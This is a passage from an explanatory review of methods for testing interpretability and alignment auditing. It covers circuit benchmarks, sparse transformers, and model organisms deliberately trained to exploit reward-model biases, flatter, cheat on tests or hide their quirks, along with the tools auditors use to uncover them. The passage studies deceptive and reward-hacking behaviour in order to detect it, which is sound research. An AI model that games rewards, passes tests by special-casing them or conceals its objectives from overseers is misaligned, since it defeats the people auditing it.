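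Gupta and colleagues avoid depending on one threshold by plotting the two rates against each other for many thresholds and measuring the area under the curve, called the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen true connection scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Here the true connection scores higher in 18 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.9. A perfect method would get 1, and guessing would get about 0.5.

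A low false-positive rate can be misleading in larger networks. If 40 of a network's 5,000 possible connections belong to the circuit, a false-positive rate of 1% adds about 50 false connections, more than the 40 real ones.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main models to compare five variants of existing methods. ACDC works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and dropping the ones with little effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much faster because it estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages gradients at several points. Subnetwork probing learns which components or connections can be removed without harming performance.

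| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC's AUROC is higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 54% | 0.03 |

The middle column compares a randomly chosen ACDC score with one from the other method, so 50% would mean no difference. ACDC clearly beat plain EAP and the component version of subnetwork probing, but its lead over the other two was small. Earlier tests had found subnetwork probing about as good as ACDC, but they relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand. Such circuits are a doubtful standard because, in GPT-2, Gupta and colleagues found that some components outside the published name-completion circuit affected the output more than some inside it.

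Part of ACDC's lead may come from how the benchmark's models were made. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until every swap worked. This would hurt plain EAP and subnetwork probing more than ACDC, because only the first two rely on gradients.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used 16 InterpBench models to test a newer method, CircuitLasso. On average, CircuitLasso added 0.44 false connections per model and missed 1.90 true ones. EAP-IG added 0.54 and missed 1.65, making slightly fewer errors in total. The paper argues that false connections usually do more harm than missing ones, which would favour CircuitLasso. For every method tested, at least 72% of the errors were missed connections.

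### Networks with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes networks whose circuits formed during training and were not designed in advance. The OpenAI researchers trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

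To find a circuit, Gao and colleagues choose a simple task and search for the smallest set of nodes that can still do it when all other nodes are fixed at their average activations. A node is a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a similarly small unit. Across 20 tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model that predicted text equally well.

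One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark.

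Gao and colleagues also tested a prediction based on another circuit, which determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than finding a small circuit alone, because the search hadn't used those long lists.

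OpenAI released the weights and pruned circuits of all the sparse models in the paper, along with code for viewing the circuits. Other groups can use these to check the explanations, but the circuits come from a search that can go wrong, so they aren't ground truth in the way a Tracr program is.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained new sparse models on simple stories and largely replicated the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit that could perform a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The equivalent real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

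In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. The examples used in the search always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target accuracy on these examples. When both names had the same gender, the full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, but many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely because they relied on a shortcut that the model didn't use.

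Drori blames the search rather than sparse training. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that using averages might have been more faithful. Sparse models may still be easier to read without any search. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models.

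### What success and failure on a small model mean

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so a method could recover every planted circuit and still fail on a language model, which performs thousands of tasks with the same components and so has overlapping circuits. Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders because the InterpBench models have too few features for the results to mean much. Sparse transformers are closer to real language models, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to reach the level of leading models.

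Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the right circuit in a tiny model won't give faithful results in a large one. Lindner and colleagues also treat compiled models as a minimum test. This is a good argument when the small model is easier in every way that matters to the method, but it isn't always. Lindner and colleagues point out that a method might depend on something that real models have and compiled ones lack. Plain EAP may be an example, if the unusually small gradients caused its poor scores.

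An interpretability tool's failure is most useful when it reveals a cause that researchers can look for in larger models. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (2026) gives an example, using a network with hand-set weights. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output but had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly, so a circuit map would have shown one step where the network takes two.

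The cause was the sparsity penalty, which increases much more when a later layer gains a new feature than when an early feature writes to more layers. If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should rely heavily on early features. In GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while ordinary transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the predicted word came from the first two layers, though this comparison is weaker because it used transcoders from two different projects. Both results match the pattern expected from the four-input network, but neither proves that the circuit maps are wrong, since nobody knows the true circuits in these models.

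## Language models trained to hide a behaviour

Researchers can plant a behaviour, or quirk, in a full-sized language model and ask other people to find it. They don't yet know how to train such a model around a circuit designed in advance, so they know which behaviour they planted but not the mechanism that produces it. These model organisms can therefore show whether a method helps an investigator discover what a model does, but not whether a map of its circuits is right.

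### Planting a quirk

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a typical procedure. One of their quirks is to give nothing but praise to people who work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. To plant a quirk like this in Llama 3.3 70B, they went through five stages:

1. They wrote a short description of the quirk and assigned it to PRISM-4, an invented AI model from an invented company.
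2. They generated one of two kinds of training data. For transcript distillation, another language model played PRISM-4 in conversations based on 3,000 scenarios, including borderline ones where the quirk might not belong. A further 3,000 conversations started from ordinary user messages. For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model invented a story in which researchers discover the quirk in PRISM-4, and a second model turned the story into 40,000 documents.
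3. They fine-tuned Llama on one kind of data.
4. They put the new model in situations that should bring out the quirk. A judge model scored its replies from 1 to 10, and they compared the scores with those of the original Llama.
5. They trained the model not to reveal the quirk when someone asks about it.

*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) rebuilt this pipeline for four quirks. It quotes one of the training documents, a letter about a disputed invoice for PRISM-4's writing services. Documents like this describe how PRISM-4 behaves, and the model learns to behave the same way.

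Before the fifth stage, models trained on documents admitted their quirk on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. One likely reason is that the documents describe the quirk, whereas the transcripts only give examples of it. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, suggest that models trained on transcripts may lack reportable knowledge of their own quirks.

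The fifth stage trains the model not to admit its quirks, since an investigator could otherwise just ask. Researchers collect conversations in which someone presses the model about its quirks, along with replies that reveal the quirk and replies that don't. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the replies that don't. A method called KTO also uses the revealing replies as examples to avoid. After KTO, the models trained on transcripts admitted their quirks about 1% of the time, and those trained on documents about 2%.

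Some groups also train a control, a matching model without the quirk. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made five model organisms that misbehave only when their instructions indicate that nobody will review the reply. In that case, one of them leaves out warnings about obvious dangers, while its control always gives them. Kane and colleagues tried ten black-box attacks on each model, and the attacks produced the bad behaviour about as often in the controls as in the model organisms. Without the controls, they could have mistaken some of those responses for evidence of the hidden behaviour.

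### Secret words, bad advice and false beliefs

The simplest public model organisms play the party game Taboo. Each gives hints about one secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. Cywiński and colleagues introduced them in 2025 to test methods such as the logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Scoring is easy because the answer is a single word. But the investigator knows from the start that the model is hiding a word, so the task is much narrower than a real investigation.

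Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, and the models unexpectedly gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Turner and colleagues (2025) released smaller open models that show the same effect after training on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice. Researchers choose the training data for these models but not the wider misbehaviour, so the ground truth is less exact than for a planted quirk. The training can also damage other abilities. Prasanna and colleagues had to leave such models out of a mathematics experiment because the ones they had trained were no longer good enough at mathematics.

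Researchers make a false-belief model by fine-tuning a language model on documents that treat invented facts as true. One public example has learned false claims about baking cakes and writing comments in Python code. Researchers have a list of the invented facts, so they can check whether a method recovers small details. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports a method that recovers planted names and numbers word for word by comparing the fine-tuned model's predictions with those of the original model.

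Such comparisons also pick up incidental features of the training documents. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* notes that the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing one fictional character. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) examined the model with false beliefs about cakes and code. One of the "topics" it found consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the documents' headings.

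### The 2025 auditing game

In the families above, the investigator usually knows roughly what to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a harder test, in which four teams had to find out what was wrong with a model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it.

The hidden objective involved reward models, which imitate human ratings and which developers often use to score a chatbot's replies during training. A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 such mistakes, which they called biases. One of these biases was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even recipes for omelettes.

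The researchers first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented all 52 biases as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five. The model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit. The biases have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, they all lead to higher scores. This is good evidence that the model had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of separate habits. At first the model readily admitted to this objective, so the researchers also trained it not to.

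The four teams began with an open-ended investigation. Three had a representative sample of the model's training data, and the fourth had no access to it. The organisers then told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to say that the model was exploiting errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

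The three teams with access to the training data won, and the team without it lost. The winning teams found the small part of the data that described the biases. They could then get the full list by reading the documents or by asking the model what it knew about biases in reward models.

The auditors also questioned the model in less usual ways. When they asked it to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the beginning of its reply, a technique called prefilling, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models. It could also reveal information when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, because its training against confession had covered only its own side.

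The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a prompt about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active. One of these features was also active on the training documents about reward models, which led the team to the answer.

The researchers found the crucial documents just as well with an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, when they used the same prompt as the query. The team's victory is therefore weak evidence that the SAE was necessary, although the SAE had at first appeared to extract information that the model had learned but did not reveal.

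SAEs did better in a second test. An auditor who notices chocolate in the omelette recipe might use the recipe as the query. Semantic search returns other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes the recipe include some about biases in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and confirmed that the features helped cause the chocolate to appear.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared. Only one team lacked the data, so the game can't separate the effect of the data from that team's abilities. A problem in a real model also might not have a small set of documents that explains it.

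The company later gave the same challenge to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent won 42% of the time, according to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A newer technique, the natural language autoencoder, uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to try to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents with the baseline tools, and could do so without the training data. The descriptions sometimes contain false details, so they are more useful as leads than as proof.

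### A public copy of the game's model

Outsiders couldn't check these results directly, because the model was a version of Claude. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). They released the new model and its training data, including the original documents about the 52 biases.

The first stage used those same documents. The original's second stage used reinforcement learning, which is hard to set up with open software, so the replication used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. For each prompt, the researchers sampled several replies and scored each one by how many of the relevant biases it exploited. They paired the two highest-scoring replies with the two lowest. They held back five biases, as Anthropic had. A final round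 of DPO trained the model to conceal its objective.

They then tested how closely the copy matched the original:

| Test | Original (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | Copy (Llama 3.3 70B) |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits biases held back from training | Yes | Yes |
| Exploits a new bias described in the prompt, more than a similar preference of someone else | Gap grew by 11 percentage points over training | Small increase, within the margin of error |
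| Reveals the biases when writing the user's messages | 1.2% of samples | Close to zero |
| Reveals them when completing a text about "the assistant" | 11.4% of samples | Close to zero |

The copy passes the most important test, since it exploits the held-back biases, which it was never trained to exploit. This result depended on the training method. When the researchers fine-tuned the model only on high-scoring replies, it exploited those biases less often than it had before. They suspect that their filter missed some replies that could have exploited a held-back bias but didn't, which would have taught the model not to exploit those biases.

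The second test gives a less clear result. A model with a general objective of getting high scores should exploit a newly announced preference more when the preference belongs to a reward model than when it belongs to, say, a mathematician. The original model showed this difference much more clearly than the copy. The copy may therefore have a weaker general objective, even though it is better at concealing what it was trained to hide.

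The original model and the copy are similar enough to serve the same purpose, but a method's score on one doesn't predict its score on the other. For example, an auditor who relied on having the model write the user's messages would sometimes succeed with the original but almost never with the copy.

The replication also includes a short test with a published SAE for the ordinary Llama model. Feature 30277 was active when the copy exploited several unrelated biases, such as recommending films and adding unnecessary decimal places. It was also active on the documents about the biases. In the ordinary model, however, it mostly responds to chemistry and other technical text. The researchers didn't run a new auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have understood what the feature meant.

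### AuditBench and its investigator

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people can't forget the answer once they have learned it. AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator and offers it 56 models instead of one. The models have 14 quirks, which include flattering the user, inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and becoming more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. Each quirk comes in four versions:

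14 quirks × 2 ways of implanting them × 2 kinds of training against confession = 56 models

The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the model and change its instructions. In most tests it also has one extra tool. It keeps a research log and a list of possible quirks, which it cuts to ten or fewer at the end. A second language model then checks whether any item on the list matches the true quirk. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

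This scoring is generous in that the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. It can also be harsh, because Llama may have odd behaviours of its own and the agent gets no credit for finding them.

The AuditBench researchers had to repair some of their models after training them. In about a fifth of the 11,060 agent transcripts they checked, the model under investigation finished its reply and then invented the user's next message. Almost all of these models had been trained with KTO, and in about 11% of the KTO training pairs the preferred "reply" was a user's message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran their experiments. In the worst-affected model, the share of flagged responses fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining ones were false alarms. The repair probably explains why the agent's success rate with chat alone is about 37%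 in the March 2026 announcement but 35.5% in the revised results.

The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It belongs to a group that the researchers call scaffolded black-box tools, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and runs them at once. In scaffolded user sampling, for example, the model under investigation writes the user's messages. The model that praises Anthropic's staff wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training data contained many of them. The agent tried such messages and saw the praise. It found this quirk in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on transcripts. None of the white-box tools helped with this quirk.

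The white-box tools did better on a model that is sceptical about AI regulation only when someone brings up specific legislation. The figures below are for the version trained on documents and then with supervised fine-tuning.

| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

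The SAE showed features about AI governance and regulation, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Even in this case, two black-box tools did at least as well as the best white-box tool.

How a model was trained also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found 51.3% of the quirks in models trained on documents and then with SFT, but only 22.2% in models trained on transcripts and then with KTO. On this hardest group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A tool tested only on the easiest group could look much more useful than it is.

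Commenters disagreed about what its results mean for interpretability when *AuditBench* appeared on the forum LessWrong. One had expected white-box tools to have an advantage, since the models had learned to resist questioning but not to disguise their activations, and saw the results as a real setback for using interpretability in audits. Another agreed but thought the results counted mainly against current tools, because researchers could still invent very different ones. The second reading seems fairer, especially since part of the problem was how the agent used the tools.

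### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on a fixed set of prompts and used a judge model, which was given the quirk, to assess whether the output pointed to that quirk. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent much, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause is that the agent didn't use some tools enough. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it could ask a model to continue a piece of plain text, it never did. The scaffolded version of this tool reliably brought out certain quirks in models trained on documents, but with the plain version the agent found them only about 15% of the time.

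Other tools misled the agent. Honesty steering adds a vector that should make the model more truthful, but the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, compared with 35.5% with chat alone. Summaries from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios, caused a similar problem. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

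The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to understand it. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. For the model that becomes peppier over time, Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

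A tool's score in isolation can overstate its value in an audit, because a judge that already knows the quirk has an easier job than an investigator who has to think of it. The gap between score and value also depends on the investigator, since a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, or an experienced person, might get more out of the same SAE features.

### New methods on the same models

Public model organisms make it easier to compare methods. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) says that developers tested earlier model-diffing methods on different models and with different metrics, so it is hard to tell which works best. Several groups have since used AuditBench or the copy of the auditing game's model.

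In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report their own quirks. They fine-tuned nearly 600 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make any copy describe its behaviour when asked. They also attached the adapter to the AuditBench models, which were not used to train it.

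AuditBench's agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool from AuditBench. The 59% shouldn't be compared with AuditBench's revised 58.0%, because the baselines in the two studies don't match. Anyone who reports a score on AuditBench needs to say which version of the models they used and run the older tools on the same version.

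Two transcript-trained models never mentioned their quirks when asked directly, but with the adapter they described the quirks in 22% and 26% of replies. This is evidence that their weights contained information about the quirks in some form.

The copy of the auditing game's model revealed 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and two without it. But the model's output never included the main thing the human teams had to discover, which was that the model was trying to get high scores from reward models.

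Kocher and colleagues tested their own method on the same copy. Diff Mining compares the logits of the fine-tuned and original models on ordinary web text. For a word v that might come next after a text x, it computes

Δ(v, x) = fine-tuned model's logit for v − original model's logit for v

Suppose the text is "The weather today is", and fine-tuning has raised the logit of "chocolate" from −2 to 1 while "sunny" has stayed at 12. The model will still write "sunny", so its output won't reveal the change, even though the logit of "chocolate" has risen by 3. The method records the 100 words with the largest increases at each of about 30,000 places in the text, then ranks words by how often they appear in these lists.

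Words related to at least a third of the 52 biases ranked near the top, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of the biases. When Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, colour words also appeared, which matches a bias that applies only in Spanish. They used the list of biases to make these matches, linking "iron" and "silicon", for instance, to a bias about quoting the atomic numbers of elements. An auditor without the list would still have to work out why those words appeared, so the tool-to-agent gap could arise here too.

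Other results confirm that how a quirk is implanted matters. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that takes the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights and keeps only its strongest direction. The method did much better than earlier ones on AuditBench models trained on documents, but hardly better than the baseline on those trained on transcripts.

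Prasanna and colleagues had a model with a hidden quirk answer ordinary requests, then trained a copy of the original Llama to imitate the answers. They hoped the copy would pick up the quirk more readily than the habit of hiding it. They did this with the 14 models that AuditBench trained on documents and then with SFT.

| Instructions during questioning | Original models that admit the quirk | Students that admit it |
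|---|---|---|
| Identity only | about 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | about 7% | 40% |
| Direct request to reveal the quirk | about 22% | 65% |

These admission rates are averages across the 14 quirks, and the students' rates come from the best point in their training. As a check, Prasanna and colleagues trained another student on a teacher without a quirk. For 12 of the 14 quirks, this student "admitted" to the quirk at most 1.5% of the time, so the training doesn't usually produce false confessions. The gains were much smaller when the teacher had been trained with KTO or the student was a smaller Llama model.

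Kane and colleagues instead measured how easily a model picks up a behaviour. They fine-tuned the model on overt examples of the behaviour but let only a fraction of the adapter's weights change. A model that already has the behaviour should need to change fewer weights to show it. For the model that is sceptical about AI regulation, they used examples of dismissing safety checks and calling for faster deployment. These are related to scepticism about regulation but not the same as it.

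They had planned to use only models that showed their quirks clearly, and seven of 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B qualified. The method separated all seven from the ordinary Qwen3-14B, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights could change. But an auditor has to suspect the right topic before choosing the examples, so the method is better at confirming a suspicion than at forming one. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes another open auditing game, in which effective methods for language models also needed some hints about the behaviour.

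Researchers have reused AuditBench's agent as well as its models. *Distill to Detect* (2026) tested models with hidden preferences, such as for owls or Fanta, by running the agent 30 times on each. The agent's task was to find a preference and name it exactly in its final report. In AuditBench, the agent gets up to ten guesses but less information about what kind of quirk to look for. Its success rates in the two studies can therefore differ greatly even if it investigates equally well in both.

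## Whether results on model organisms carry over

AuditBench's agent succeeded more than twice as often on models trained one way as on models with the same quirks trained another way. A tool's score therefore depends partly on the training method, and the usual methods don't resemble the way a fault would arise in an ordinary chatbot. A company trains its chatbot on a wide mixture of text and tasks, and any fault develops during that training. Researchers usually make a model organism by fine-tuning a finished model on one subject, which may leave traces that make the quirk unrealistically easy to find.

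### What narrow training does to a model

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes several possible side effects of narrow finetuning. The training rewards the model only for what it does on one subject, so nothing stops its behaviour elsewhere from drifting. The subject can become so prominent in the model's activations that it appears where it isn't relevant. What the model learns may also be fragile and disappear when the context changes.

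Slocum ran into the problem of prominence while implanting false facts in models: the facts sometimes came up in conversations that had little to do with them. Two colleagues applied the logit lens and found signs of the false facts in the activations before anyone had asked a relevant question. When Slocum mixed ordinary text into the training data, the models still treated the facts as true, but the facts seemed less prominent.

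In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported similar problems in several public families of model organisms. Most of the models chose between outcomes less consistently and followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from. Many still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

Some models also repeated their training data. In 15.2% of 18,584 completions, AuditBench's document-trained Qwen models mentioned PRISM-4, the fictional AI from their training documents, or its developer. In a sample of 300 of these completions, 41% had no connection to the prompt. For example, when one prompt asked what had inspired the author to write "this book", the model with the flattery quirk described its own quirk, answering that PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise had inspired the author.

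One of AuditBench's developers replied that the benchmark's core results came from its Llama models, and that the Qwen models had played little part. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, because nobody should expect a model trained to be poetic to follow instructions exactly. They agreed, however, that the quirks were too obvious for a demanding test of auditing methods.

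### The activation difference lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed how conspicuous a quirk can be inside a model. Their method, the activation difference lens, needs both the fine-tuned model and the original, but no training data and no guess about the quirk. It works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 texts that have nothing to do with the quirk. Save the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each text.
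2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at each token.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Decode each average into words, using either the logit lens or a method called Patchscope. Patchscope pastes the vector into a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeated words, so that the model continues the pattern with the word that the vector suggests.
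5. Steer with the average. Add a multiple of it to every token while the fine-tuned model answers ordinary requests, using the largest multiple that still gives coherent text.

Averaging removes whatever is particular to each text. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and fine-tuning changes them by (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.3) and (1.0, −0.1) on three texts. The average change is (1, 0). The changes to the second number varied with the text and cancelled out, leaving the shift of about 1 that fine-tuning added to the first number on all three texts.

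One of the models had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope decoded its average difference into words that included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When Minder and colleagues steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

They tested the lens on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played Taboo and one was the cat-loving model. An agent running on GPT-5 received the decoded words and the steered text, then tried to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. A judge graded its answer from 1 to 5. For a false-fact model, a 2 meant the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required specific facts.

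| What the agent had | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Lens results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent could thus do better with the lens and no questions than with 50 questions and no lens. This is a good result for the lens but a bad sign for the model organisms, because ordinary chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The narrow training was detectable even when Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with the version from before chat training. That difference also included everything the model had learned about being an assistant, yet the agent identified the quirk about as well as before.

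### Why the trace is there

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related words more likely, whatever the text.

To test this, they removed the shift while the fine-tuned model was running. They replaced the part of its activation that lies along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

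new activation = P × original activation + (I − P) × fine-tuned activation

The matrix P keeps only the part of a vector along the average difference, and the identity matrix I keeps the whole vector. In the two-number example, the average difference is (1, 0). If the original activation is (1, 1) and the fine-tuned one is (3, 2), the new activation is (1, 2).

This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the shift had helped with that task. It also made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, which fits the overfitting explanation. The result for Gemma 3 1B was unclear, because replacing almost any direction in that model did some harm.

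If narrow data causes the shift, broader data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues added web text to their 40,000 documents, in amounts ranging from a tenth as much to twice as much. Adding even a tenth as much weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts, no agent averaged a grade above 2. They therefore recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible, as long as the model still learns what it is supposed to.

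That condition can be hard to meet. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the background level with only a tenth as much web text, but the model's belief in the false facts also weakened. The other models showed a milder trade-off of the same kind. Some of the trace may therefore have disappeared because the quirk was weaker.

### The Model Organism Lottery

A quirk that a model shows in 80% of relevant replies is probably easier for a tool to detect than one it shows in 10%, however researchers trained the model. If researchers compare two models that differ in both training method and quirk strength, they can't tell which difference explains a tool's success. AuditBench varied the training method but didn't match its models for quirk strength.

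*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) did match them. It implanted each of three harmless quirks in two small models, Gemma 3 1B and OLMo 2 1B: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in any military discussion. OLMo 2's developers have published its training data.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training recipes. Six fine-tuned a finished model using transcripts, synthetic documents or direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without unrelated data mixed in. For the seventh, integrated DPO, which was meant to be more realistic, they reran a stage of OLMo's original training with the quirk added to fewer than 2.5% of its 378,301 preference pairs. Three quirks, two base models and seven recipes make 42 models, and extra versions brought the total to 61.

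For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all the recipes produced it about equally often on a set of relevant prompts. The rates were roughly 30% for the cake facts, 12% for Italian food and 75% for submarines. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the models showed their quirks only 0.14% of the time on average. The researchers also gave ordinary replies from each model to an investigator model without telling it the quirk. The investigator could often identify the submarine quirk in OLMo models trained on documents, so the researchers left the document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

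The researchers then used the 61 models' recipes to make teachers for 96 "students". Each student was a clean model that learned the quirk by imitating a teacher's replies. Some teachers had no special training and were just instructed to show the quirk. Gemma teachers taught OLMo students, and OLMo teachers taught Gemma students, because a trait can pass between closely related models through hidden patterns in the text. The researchers matched the students for strength as well.

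Szablewski and colleagues tried four white-box methods: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens, which resembles the logit lens but corrects for differences in how layers represent information. Activation oracles gave the most complete comparison. The oracle described how the activations of the quirky and original models differed on 20 unrelated prompts. The investigator read the descriptions and guessed the quirk, and a judge model graded the guess.

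| Models | Correct with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO models only | 10.8% |
| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of transcript-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of DPO-trained teachers | 5.6% |

A rate of 5.6% is close to no signal, because the researchers estimated that false matches could reach 6.4% in the worst case. They made this estimate by scoring guesses about one quirk against the description of another. These students showed their quirks about as often as their teachers did, so weaker behaviour can't explain the drop. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data has an unnatural style, which leaves traces in the teacher. The student is trained only on the teacher's replies, which mostly read like ordinary text.

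This result could be consistent with the work by Prasanna and colleagues described in the last section, even though their students confessed to quirks that the teachers concealed. Prasanna and colleagues measured what the students said, and their teachers and students shared the same base model. Distillation could remove a habit of secrecy and also make a quirk harder to read from the activations.

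The results also depended on the base model and the source of the training data. The training recipes ranked in much the same order on OLMo and Gemma for the Italian food quirk, but not for the cake facts. For the submarine quirk, models trained on pairs written entirely by a language model were generally harder to interpret than those trained on rewritten versions of existing data.

Szablewski and colleagues trained the OLMo cake models with three different orderings of the training data, and most scores barely changed. The differences between recipes are therefore unlikely to be accidents of a single run. However, this check covered only the cake quirk, on which the tools scored poorly in most cases, and low scores have less room to vary.

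### Tools against questions

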